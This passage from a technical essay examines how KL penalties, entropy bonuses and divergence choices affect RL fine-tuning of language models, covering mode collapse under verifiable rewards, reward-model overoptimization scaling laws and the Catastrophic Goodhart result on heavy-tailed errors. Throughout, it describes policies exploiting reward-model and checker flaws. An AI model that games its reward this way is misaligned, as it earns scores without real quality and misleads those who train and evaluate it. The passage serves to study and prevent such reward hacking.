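Entropy declined and then settled in the successful runs but climbed in the overoptimized ones. A developer who took rising entropy as a sign of healthy exploration would have mistaken overoptimization for progress.

Much of this happens because fluent summaries are a small share of all possible texts. Supervised training concentrates the policy on them, and spreading probability more evenly among them can raise entropy only so far. Nearly all further entropy has to come from text that the supervised model would hardly ever write, where the reward model's scores are also least reliable. The entropy bonus rewards the policy for moving toward that text, while the reference-likelihood term penalizes it.

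The correlation alone doesn't prove that the bonus caused the damage. A policy that has drifted into unfamiliar text may become less certain of each next token, whatever caused the drift. The bonus was also fairly weak. Because of the division by length, a policy that writes random tokens can earn at most 10.8α more than one that always writes the same text.

Çağatan and Akgün provide better evidence with runs that penalized entropy instead of rewarding it. At 1 billion parameters and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, where every entropy bonus had failed, the penalty prevented overoptimization and produced a competitive model. It did not work on the larger model, where it was either so strong that learning stalled or so weak that the policy overoptimized anyway.

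The experiment is small, with one summarization dataset, two models that were already old in 2025 and a language model as judge. The entropy runs and the KL runs mostly used different learning rates, which makes them harder to compare, although the 10⁻⁶ runs at 1 billion parameters do match. Çağatan and Akgün tested both terms together, entropy alone and neither, but not the reference-likelihood term alone, so we can't tell whether the entropy half of the KL penalty contributed anything to the good runs. They also scored only one greedy summary per post, which measures quality but not variety, so the results don't show whether an entropy bonus would have kept the summaries diverse. They are decent evidence that it can't replace the reference when a learned reward model supplies the score.

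### Verifiable rewards without a KL penalty

In the opposite case, the reward is reliable and the only concern is keeping the answers varied. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks a final answer or runs code against tests, and usually gives a reward of 1 or 0. The common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more probable.

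Recipes for reasoning models often dropped the KL penalty to speed up learning, according to Lambert's *Lecture 10*, a 2026 lecture on regularization. GLM-5's developers removed it for that reason, and the recipes for the Kimi models from K2 to K3 have neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. In TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and his co-authors found that a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero. Lambert attributes the trend to verifiable rewards being much less prone to overoptimization than learned reward models.

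A checker that compares final answers can still be gamed, because it will accept the right number at the end of a bad argument. Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) concede in *The Illusion of Diversity* that passing the check does not guarantee that every step of the reasoning is correct. They trained against one mathematics checker and evaluated with a stricter one, which exposes some of the gaming but doesn't stop the policy from learning it.

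Accuracy rose without the penalty, and diversity fell. This happens even though the reward treats all correct answers alike. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, give the reason in one equation. Let p be the probability of an outcome and a its advantage, meaning its reward minus the policy's average reward. Under idealized gradient ascent, the balance between outcomes i and j changes as

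$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

Suppose a policy gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another correct answer 10%, and wrong answers otherwise. The average reward is 0.4, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.6. But the common answer gets a push of 0.18 and the rare one only 0.06, because the policy samples the common answer three times as often. As the common answer's lead grows, the policy samples it even more often, which widens the lead further.

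A policy that splits evenly between two correct answers gets the same reward as one that always gives the first, so the objective alone doesn't push it toward either. The advantages also shrink as wrong answers disappear, which slows the drift toward a single answer. For equally good answers, then, Sinha and colleagues go too far when they blame the objective itself and conclude that collapse is inevitable whatever the exploration or regularization. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) are more precise in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, where they say that binary rewards alone don't favour concentration, but the way training samples answers and updates the policy does.

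When several answers earn equal reward, even a small entropy bonus would in principle favour spreading probability evenly across them, but it may be too weak in practice. When Sinha and colleagues trained GRPO with an entropy bonus on a grid with four equally rewarded regions, the policy still put most of its probability on one. They recovered all four by instead dividing each reward by the share of the group's samples that reached the same outcome. This would be risky with a learned reward model, because an overrated answer that appeared once in a group of 16 would have its reward multiplied by 16.

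Diversity can keep falling after the policy has stopped making mistakes. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied a small transformer that learns to find paths between points in a network. They proved that under plain policy-gradient training without a KL penalty, once wrong steps have vanished, the policy's expected distance from an even spread over correct steps never shrinks. In their experiment, the model reached 100% training accuracy and kept narrowing until it produced a single path for each pair of points. Its accuracy on new pairs also fell. The narrowing comes from sampling noise. When every answer earns a reward of 1, the updates cancel on average, but each one favours the answer that was sampled, and an answer that has become rare is seldom sampled again. GRPO partly avoids this version of the problem,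 because a group in which every answer is correct has no above-average members and produces no update.

RLVR is therefore a natural experiment on the two functions of the KL penalty. When a checker replaces the reward model, staying near familiar text becomes largely unnecessary, but outputs still lose variety. In the Pythia runs, rewarding variety did not solve the reliability problem. Together, these results are good evidence that the two problems are distinct. They are weaker evidence that separate controls would solve both, because the RLVR and Pythia runs differ in task, model and algorithm as well as in the kind of reward.

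### Diversity among correct answers

Falling entropy is poor evidence of lost variety in these runs. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, show why by splitting the entropy of a policy with accuracy ρ into three parts:

$$H(\pi) = h(\rho) + \rho\,H(\pi^+) + (1-\rho)\,H(\pi^-)$$

H(π⁺) is the entropy among correct answers, H(π⁻) is the entropy among wrong ones, and h(ρ) is the uncertainty about whether an answer will be correct, which never exceeds 0.69 nats. In their experiments, wrong answers usually had several times the entropy of correct ones. For example, if wrong answers have 60 nats of entropy and correct ones have 20, raising accuracy from 30% to 80% with both entropies fixed lowers total entropy from 48.6 nats to 28.5, even though the correct answers are as varied as before. *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) found a similar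 pattern using a measure based on the similarity of responses. Incorrect reasoning accounted for much of the apparent diversity, especially in models without instruction training.

Fu and colleagues raise a similar objection to plain entropy bonuses in RLVR. They argue that wrong solutions so outnumber right ones that a bonus for spreading out mostly produces a wider range of mistakes. Unlike with the odd summaries, the checker catches these errors, so the result is lower accuracy rather than an inflated score.

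To find out whether variety among correct answers really declines, d'Aliberti and colleagues built ModeBench, a set of problems with many valid solutions and a checker that identifies which one the model found. The problems include graph colouring, arithmetic puzzles and short Python programs. Their measure is the probability that two correct answers to the same problem are different solutions:

$$1 - \sum_c q_c^2$$

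where q_c is the share of correct answers that use solution c. An even split between two solutions scores 0.5 and a 90/10 split scores 0.18. Accuracy doesn't enter the formula, so a model can't raise its score merely by being right more often.

Training Qwen2.5-3B with three RLVR objectives on five kinds of problem reduced measured variety in 14 of the 15 comparisons. In the worst case, the number of Python problems the model solved in more than one way dropped from 73 of 128 to 22.

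Larger commercial models gave even less varied answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol coloured every graph correctly in eight attempts at each of 128 problems, but produced only 1.16 different colourings per problem on average. Sampling more barely increased the variety. On Python problems with several hundred possible solutions, 500 attempts found between one and four. Developers trained these models in many ways, so the figures don't show that RLVR caused the lack of variety.

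When a checker can tell right answers from wrong ones, training can reward variety among the right answers alone. Fu and colleagues add a term called effective entropy to the GRPO objective. This term is −Σ π log π, summed over correct answers only. Adding it raised average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks for models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, though the results over 32 attempts were mixed.

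Effective entropy depends on accuracy as well as variety. In the notation above, it equals ρH(π⁺) − ρ log ρ. With 20 nats of entropy among correct answers, doubling accuracy from 30% to 60% nearly doubles effective entropy, from 6.4 to 12.3, without adding any new methods. Fu and colleagues acknowledge this and tested variety separately. They compared equal numbers of correct answers on problems that both models solved, and found more distinct strategies after training with effective entropy. They don't test the risk that the bonus encourages answers that exploit a flaw in the checker. The bonus is largest for rare answers that pass the check, which includes these exploits.

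d'Aliberti and colleagues instead store one example of each solution that the model discovers and keep training on all of them equally. A solution found once then gets as much practice as one found a thousand times. This improved both accuracy and variety on all five kinds of problem, but it depends on a checker that can tell solutions apart, which few real tasks have.

### What a KL penalty preserves, and in which direction

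Restoring the KL penalty slows the narrowing. Wang and colleagues show that the policy then settles at an optimum of the same form as in RLHF. The reference is the base model (the model before reinforcement learning), and the reward is the chance that a step belongs to a valid path. The penalty therefore preserves only the variety the base model already had. In their path-finding experiment, stronger penalties preserved more distinct paths but lowered training accuracy.

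Part of that drawback is avoidable. An ordinary KL penalty penalizes the policy for raising the probability of correct answers, which is the point of training. Huang and colleagues propose conditional KL, which penalizes only changes in the balance among correct answers. It takes the log density ratio of each correct answer in a group, subtracts the average over the correct ones, and penalizes what is left. Making every correct answer ten times more likely incurs no penalty, but favouring one over the rest does. On Qwen3-1.7B, one setting of conditional KL preserved about as much entropy among correct answers as an ordinary KL penalty and reached higher accuracy. Training with no penalty gave the best accuracy on problems like those in the training set but collapsed on a much harder competition set.

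Other researchers change the direction of the divergence. The standard penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), is the *reverse* KL, and it averages over the policy's responses. The *forward* KL, KL(π_ref‖π), averages log(π_ref/π) over the reference's responses, so it grows without limit when the policy abandons something that the reference often writes. The usual labels are "mode-seeking" for reverse KL, because a policy can satisfy it by keeping one cluster of good answers, and "mass-covering" for forward KL, because the policy has to cover them all. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two and never exceeds 0.69 nats. Two simple cases show how differently the three behave:

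| Change in the policy | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts one of two equally common answers to one in a million | 0.69 | 6.2 | 0.22 |
| Gives 10% of its probability to text that the reference writes once in a million | 1.06 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

Forward KL penalizes lost variety heavily and strange new text lightly, while reverse KL does the opposite. The light penalty on strange text matters little if a program checks the answers, but with a learned reward model it would leave the policy with almost no protection against responses like F.

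*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that maximizing reward plus an entropy bonus is a reverse-KL problem with e^{r/α} as the target. The paper traces the collapse of RLVR policies to this "mode-seeking" objective, but the exact minimum of a reverse KL is the target itself, with all its modes. Collapse onto one mode requires another cause, such as a model that can't represent the whole target, training that stops early, or a target that is already narrow because α is close to zero. The last of these applies to GRPO, which normally has no entropy bonus.

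Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared the options directly in *The Choice of Divergence*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to write database queries and tested it on Bird, the benchmark that matched the training data, and on Spider, which uses other databases. The table gives the percentage of questions solved in one greedy attempt and the percentage solved at least once in 16 attempts.

| Training | Bird, 1 attempt | Bird, 16 attempts | Spider, 1 attempt | Spider, 16 attempts |
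|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 |

On Bird, all four kinds of training increased the number of questions solved in one attempt but reduced the number solved within 16 attempts. Reverse KL preserved as much of the 16-attempt result as forward KL did, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that reverse KL is a primary cause of collapse. On Spider, forward KL scored five points higher than reverse KL.

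The comparison also changes which questions are penalized, not just the divergence. For their forward-KL and Jensen–Shannon methods, Li and colleagues first sampled the starting model eight times on each question. They applied the penalty only to questions it answered correctly at least six times, using those correct answers, so the model kept training on its own successes while it explored on harder questions. When they applied both the reward and the penalty to every question, the 16-attempt score on Bird rose to 76.6, above the starting model's, but the single-attempt score fell to 57.4, below that of GRPO with no penalty. The choice of questions therefore mattered a good deal, as well as the formula.

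### Forgetting as a further reason for an anchor

A policy trained with a perfect checker can still lose abilities that the checker doesn't test. Li and colleagues gave mathematics problems to models trained on database queries, allowing several attempts at each. The starting model averaged 60.4%. Training with GRPO and no penalty lowered the average to 52.4%, and training with reverse KL, the standard penalty, lowered it to 48.5%. The average stayed close to the starting model's with forward KL (61.0%) and Jensen–Shannon (60.2%).

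Reinforcement learning has some built-in protection against forgetting because it trains on the model's own outputs. According to Lambert's summary of *RL's Razor* (2026), Shenfeld and colleagues found that, of the many policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to reach ones close to the original. They could predict how much a model would forget from its forward KL divergence on the new task's data, with an R² of 0.96. Forward KL is averaged over the original model's responses. This finding fits the result for database queries, where rehearsing correct queries under a forward KL was enough to preserve mathematical ability that the model never practised.

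## How well KL distance tracks reward-model error

A KL penalty protects against a flawed reward model only if its errors grow with the policy's distance from the reference. A developer can then find a safe distance and hold the policy to it. The penalty does little good if the policy can reach large errors after moving only slightly. In experiments, true reward rises and then falls fairly predictably as KL divergence grows, but the curve depends on the reward model and the training method. A proof also shows that, for some kinds of error, no KL limit is small enough to protect against them.

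### The gold-model experiment

Measuring overoptimization with human judges is expensive because every point on the curve needs many new judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They set aside 10% for validation and trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest.

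They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using PPO and best-of-n separately. In nearly every PPO run, they set the KL penalty to zero so that the policy could drift freely. Best-of-n draws n responses from the unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence from the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing.

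One question from the experiment was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, a small proxy with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23. Among 100, it scored a sentence about tornadoes highest, at 0.90, but the gold score fell from 0.48 for the sponge to −0.34. Among 30,000, the top answer described a pothole, and the gold model scored that answer at 0.55, higher than the sponge. So the gold model makes mistakes too, and the experiment measures only how far a proxy departs from the gold model's labels. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out the gap between those labels and what people want.

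### The two laws and their peaks

Gao and colleagues wrote their results in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence. For small changes to a policy, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so d behaves more like an ordinary distance. With the original policy's gold score set to zero, two formulas fit the data:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

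The constants a and b differ between the methods. Roughly, a describes how much true reward the policy gains as it starts to move away from the initial policy, and b describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain.

The best-of-n curve has slope a − 2bd, which reaches zero at d = a/2b. The slope of the reinforcement learning curve is a − b − b log d, which reaches zero when log d = a/b − 1. Putting these values back into the formulas gives the best gold score that each method can achieve:

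| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | a/2b | e^(a/b − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | a²/4b | b e^(a/b − 1) |
| Distance at which the whole gain is lost | a/b | e^(a/b) |
| KL at that point, relative to the peak | 4 times | 7.4 times |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less satisfactory because its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small d. Alternatives without that defect either extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant.

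In this setup, KL divergence was a good guide to reward-model error across two policy sizes. Policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters trained against the same proxy reached their best gold scores at nearly the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both.

The safe distance depends heavily on the reward model, though, so a KL limit that suits one is a poor guide to what would suit another. Larger proxies had a smaller b, while a stayed about constant for reinforcement learning. If b fell from a/2 to a/4, the peak would move from a KL divergence of 7.4 nats to one of about 400. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, and training on the same comparisons four times was no substitute for new ones.

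Results are not always this consistent across policy sizes. When Çağatan and Akgün trained policies with an entropy bonus and no reference, the 2.8-billion-parameter policy was severely overoptimized at KL divergences where the 1-billion and 6.9-billion policies did not immediately collapse.

### Why reinforcement learning spends more KL

Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, and also to overoptimize the proxy reward model to the same degree. Best-of-n stays close to the original policy. It changes the odds of responses only according to their proxy scores, and its divergence grows roughly with log n, so drawing ten times as many responses adds about 2.3 nats.

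PPO changes the network's weights, and each update starts where the last one ended. If the updates keep pushing in a similar direction, d grows in proportion to the number of steps and KL divergence grows with its square, which is about what Gao and colleagues observed. Weight updates can also change things that affect neither score, such as the choice between two equally good phrasings, and these changes add to the divergence too.

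Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence shouldn't be used to compare the amount of optimization between methods. The proxy score was a better common scale because the two methods had more similar gold scores at equal proxy scores. However, reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores, and its gold score eventually reached a higher peak.

### A penalty that worked like early stopping

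Gao and colleagues tested the KL penalty by training a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size with several penalty strengths. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller KL divergence, but the curves of gold score against divergence overlapped for all the strengths. A developer could have reached any point on these curves by training without a penalty and stopping at the right time.

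At any given divergence, penalized runs had higher proxy scores than unpenalized ones, which follows from the standard objective. The gold score didn't improve along with the proxy score, so the extra proxy reward was error. In this experiment, the penalty limited how far the policy moved but didn't steer it towards responses that the proxy scored more accurately.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* warns that its least secure finding, the apparent equivalence between a KL penalty and early stopping, could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. In the comments on leogao's forum version, a reader asked whether the team had measured this equivalence. A team member replied that they had only observed that the gold curves overlapped, and that they were less confident in this result than in the others. Another reader pointed out that the penalized and unpenalized policies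 can't be the same, because their proxy scores differ. In reply, the team suggested that penalized runs take many more steps to reach a given KL divergence, and that the extra steps may do something odd. They had seen the effect in other environments but not with some other hyperparameters.

The second reader also gave a reason to expect the equivalence to fail for good reward models. If the proxy were nearly identical to the gold model, more proxy reward per nat of KL would also mean more gold reward, so the finding may apply mainly to weak proxies. PPO's own limit on update size makes the result harder to interpret, because it slowed the drift even in runs with no KL penalty.

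In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), PPO with an ordinary proxy did much better with a KL penalty than without one, and the unpenalized policy ended with a low win rate and a high divergence. This doesn't contradict the finding of Gao and colleagues, because they compared policies at equal divergence, and they would also expect a run that nobody stops early to do badly. Both results imply that something has to limit the drift, but they leave open whether it must be a penalty.

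### The same curve without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO and related methods overoptimize even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries with DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, using seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence grew, and many runs peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data.

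The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The evidence that win rates rise and then fall is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the logarithm in the formula.

Model size mattered more here than it did for Gao and colleagues. The 1-billion-parameter models drifted furthest and overoptimized almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no overoptimization. One likely reason is that in DPO the policy also serves as the reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model.

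Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to responses that the dataset doesn't contain. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one for the second over the first. If the reference model gives those two equal probability, any policy that also gives them equal probability minimizes DPO's loss. The policy could give them 50% each, or it could give them 0.1% each and put 99.8% on the third response, which nobody has judged. The loss uses the reference model's probabilities only for responses in the dataset, so it doesn't penalize the policy for favoring the third.

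### How far the comparisons can take a policy

Gao and colleagues found no tidy formula for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simplified model. Each possible response has an independent true reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A given prompt makes a fraction p of all responses relevant, and the developer has M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats. The average gain in true reward over the reference can then be no larger than

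$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The formula contains two separate limits. The limit from K follows from a standard inequality. For any quantity f, the average of f under a new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the reference policy. Let f be t times a response's reward above the mean, for some t > 0. Since the reference policy does not depend on the rewards, t times the gain is at most K + t²σ²/2. Dividing by t and minimizing over t gives σ√(2K).

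The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The developer knows nothing about the others, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. The best of m normal draws is, on average, at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean, and a slightly more careful version of this argument gives the formula.

Aouad and colleagues therefore advise setting the KL budget near log(pM). With M = 100,000 comparisons and p = 1%, that is 6.9 nats. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the budget by only 2.3 nats and the limit on the gain by about 14%. The rule is hard to apply literally because nobody can directly observe p, which represents how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another.

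They tested the dependence on M, the number of comparisons, by increasing it from 600 to 300,000, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 responses. For the smallest proxy, a line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M. A line in log M explained 99.0%, so the square root is hard to confirm at that size. For the two larger proxies, √(log M) fitted significantly better than log M. They used no human labels and trained no policies.

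The theory explains why returns diminish but not why true reward falls after its peak. In this model, an ideal proxy scores each response at its average true reward given the comparisons, which is the overall mean for a response that nobody has compared. A policy's expected proxy reward then equals its expected true reward, so raising KL above log(pM) nats is wasteful but harmless. True reward falls only if the proxy assigns confident high scores that the comparisons don't support.

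### What a rare response costs

A single response is enough to show how KL divergence can miss this kind of error. Suppose the reference policy produces a response once in a million times, and training raises its probability to 1%, taking the difference evenly from everything else. The cost is

$$0.01\,\log\frac{0.01}{0.000001} + 0.99\,\log\frac{0.99}{0.999999} \approx 0.08 \text{ nats}$$

If the reward model overrates this response by 100, the change adds 1 to the average proxy score and nothing to the true reward. A policy that stopped writing 8% of the reference's output would have the same KL divergence, by the log(1/f) rule, but would not be exposed to the error.

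KL divergence is low here because the logarithm turns a density ratio of 10,000 into 9.2, and the policy produces the response only 1% of the time. The chi-squared divergence, which uses the ratio itself, is about 100 for the same change.

With 1,000 draws, best-of-n has about a 0.1% chance of drawing the same response at least once, so even if the response is always selected when drawn, it adds only 0.1 to the average proxy score. The best-of-n policy has a KL divergence of 5.9 nats, about 70 times that of the first policy, but its error is a tenth as large.

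Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove that a policy's average reward error is at most the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution, multiplied by the square root of one plus the policy's chi-squared divergence from that distribution. If the reward model was trained on the reference's responses and is exact on all of them except the rare response, its root-mean-square error is 0.1, which would look excellent in testing. The multiplier is about 10, so the limit on the policy's average error is about 1, which matches the actual error.

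An error of 100 is huge for a reward model whose scores usually differ by a few points. Whether smaller errors matter depends on β. At the optimum of the standard objective, an error of size E multiplies the odds of an overrated response by e^{E/β}. If all other responses score zero, an overrated response with reference probability q makes up half the output once E reaches β log(1/q). For a one-in-a-million response, that threshold is 13.8β. With Stiennon and colleagues' β of 0.05, an error of 0.7 would be enough to reach it at the exact optimum.

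The penalty can protect against errors of every size only if larger errors are much rarer. If it can barely withstand an error of 5 that occurs once in a million responses, an error of 10 must occur no more than once in a trillion. In general, the probability of an error above E under the reference policy has to shrink at least as fast as e^{−E/β}. Some error distributions don't meet this condition for any value of β.

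### Catastrophic Goodhart

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of values above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x increases. Formally, e^{tx} P(X > x) grows without limit for every positive t. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed, while power laws, which describe the sizes of cities and many financial losses, are heavy-tailed.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a KL limit fails completely when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. They define the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true reward isn't, some policies have arbitrarily high proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy, but no more true reward than the reference policy.

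The proof builds such a policy:

1. Choose the proxy reward c to add, and a much higher threshold t.
2. Take all the responses whose proxy reward exceeds t. Multiply their probabilities by a common factor so that they make up c/t of the output, and scale everything else down to make room.
3. The average proxy reward rises by at least about c, because a fraction c/t of the responses now score more than t.
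4. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) log(1/P), where P is the reference's probability of exceeding t.
5. With a heavy tail, log(1/P) grows more slowly than t. Raising t therefore pushes the KL divergence towards zero while the gain stays at c or more.

Since c can be any number, the proxy reward has no limit. The table gives the KL divergence needed to gain at least 10 points of proxy reward this way under three reference distributions: a power law with P = 1/t³, an exponential with P = e^{−t}, and a normal with a standard deviation of 1.

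| Threshold t | Share of output above t | Power law | Exponential | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 | 50,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 | 5,000,000 |

With the power law, the policy can gain 10 points with the least KL distance by very rarely producing responses that are greatly overrated. With the normal distribution, gaining 10 points that way takes far more KL distance than shifting all the responses a little.

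A second theorem shows why the true reward doesn't improve. If a quantity is light-tailed under the reference, its average can't move far when the KL divergence is small, so the average true reward returns to the reference's level as the divergence approaches zero. This step requires the true reward to be light-tailed, but not independent of the error. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL Penalty*, a forum version of the argument, warns that if the true reward isn't light-tailed, nothing is guaranteed and its average could even fall without limit.

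The theorem shows that these policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that proxy reward and KL divergence would grow together under an ordinary penalty, so true reward could rise too. They are more worried about a fixed KL target, such as the one that Ziegler and colleagues' controller maintains. Suppose a policy can adjust the quality of its normal responses, how often it exploits an error, and how large the exploited errors are. To exploit larger errors while staying at the target, it can reduce either quality or frequency. Once the errors are very large, reducing frequency lowers proxy reward much more than reducing quality does, so the policy reduces quality.

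Limiting the reward to a fixed range prevents the catastrophe, because a bounded reward cannot have a heavy tail. It can introduce a new error, though, if the true reward has extreme values. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent with clipped profits, which would have no incentive to seek gains or avoid losses beyond the limits.

Heavy-tailed errors are also a problem without a KL term. Kwa and colleagues considered a policy that picks at random among responses with proxy rewards above a threshold. Under slightly stronger assumptions, including independence, the average true reward falls back to the reference policy's level as the threshold rises. *Whether or Where?* (2026) calculates how fast this happens for best-of-n. If the probability of an error above x shrinks like 1/x², drawing 100 times as many responses eventually cuts the gain in true reward to a tenth. With normally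 distributed errors, more draws keep raising the true reward, but slowly. When the true reward has a maximum, halving the remaining distance to it takes increasing the number of draws from 100 to about 100 million.

### When a KL penalty does work

Kwa and colleagues also give a condition under which the penalty works. If the error and the true reward are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as β falls to zero.

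This is because the optimal policy weights each response by e^{(V+X)/β}, where V is the true reward and X is the error. This weight is the product of e^{V/β} and e^{X/β}. If V and X are independent, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of V, so the policy gets the same true reward as it would with a perfect reward model at the same β. But the error increases the KL divergence without increasing the true reward, because the policy also moves towards responses with a high X. For example, if V and X are both normal with a standard deviation of 1, the policy gains 1/β in true reward for a KL divergence of 1/β². A perfect reward model would achieve the same gain with half the divergence.

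Under this condition true reward never falls, yet it fell in Gao and colleagues' experiment. They similarly argue that independent normal noise would make the gold score rise in fixed proportion to the proxy score, so they attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better and keep scoring them higher at lengths where this is no longer true.

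Errors like these depend on the true reward, and Kwa and colleagues think this dependence is the most likely way to reconcile their theory with the observed decline. When errors depend on the true reward, light tails alone don't help. In one of their examples, the true reward follows a standard normal distribution. The proxy is exact for responses with true rewards above 1 or below −1, and has normal errors with a standard deviation of 2 for those in between. The errors average zero at every level of true reward. Even so, very high proxy scores come almost entirely from the middle group, because a large error is much more common than a truly exceptional response. However strong the optimization, the policy's true reward ends up at most about 1. If the most overrated responses are bad ones, like F in the earlier example, true reward falls.

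### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The score distributions looked roughly normal for the Pythia model on random strings and for Starling on the chat model's texts, but the results for Starling on random strings were ambiguous.

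Random samples provide little information about extreme scores, so they also searched for token sequences with high Starling scores. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the chat model. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and would gain only about 0.02 in average reward. In the one-in-a-million example, by contrast, a divergence of 0.08 nats raised average reward by a full point.

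These measurements are reassuring about the most extreme failure, but a more powerful search might find higher scores, and light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors without proving them. Estimating the shape of a tail is also difficult, as the title of *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) suggests. The usual method fits a shape parameter ξ to the largest values, and a positive ξ indicates a power-law tail. With the top 1% of 16,000 samples, the standard error would be about 0.08, so the estimate could easily miss a mildly heavy tail. The test would also miss some heavy-tailed distributions, such as the lognormal, at any sample size, because their ξ is zero.

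Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does. The penalty offers no guarantee if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. If they are light-tailed, the guarantee depends on the errors being independent of the true reward, which real errors don't seem to be.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, tested the effect of a heavy tail in practice. They agree that common open reward models look roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts, so they created the heavy tail artificially. They used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy against a 0.5-billion-parameter proxy reward model, with a larger reward model as the gold standard. Before training, they raised the size of each proxy score to a power of 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. With a power of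 8, a score of 0.5 becomes 0.004 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561. The ranking of responses stays the same, so measuring how often the proxy picks the better response would not reveal the change.

With the original scores, the KL penalty kept proxy and gold rewards fairly well aligned. With the transformed scores, the gold reward rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference, while the proxy reward generally kept rising. Part of the collapse may be due to scale, because β stayed at 1 while the largest scores grew by a factor of thousands, which weakened the penalty relative to the reward. But Zhang and colleagues trained on the same transformed scores with Rényi divergences of order 2 and above, which penalize large density ratios more heavily than KL does, and in those runs the gold reward typically rose and then levelled off.

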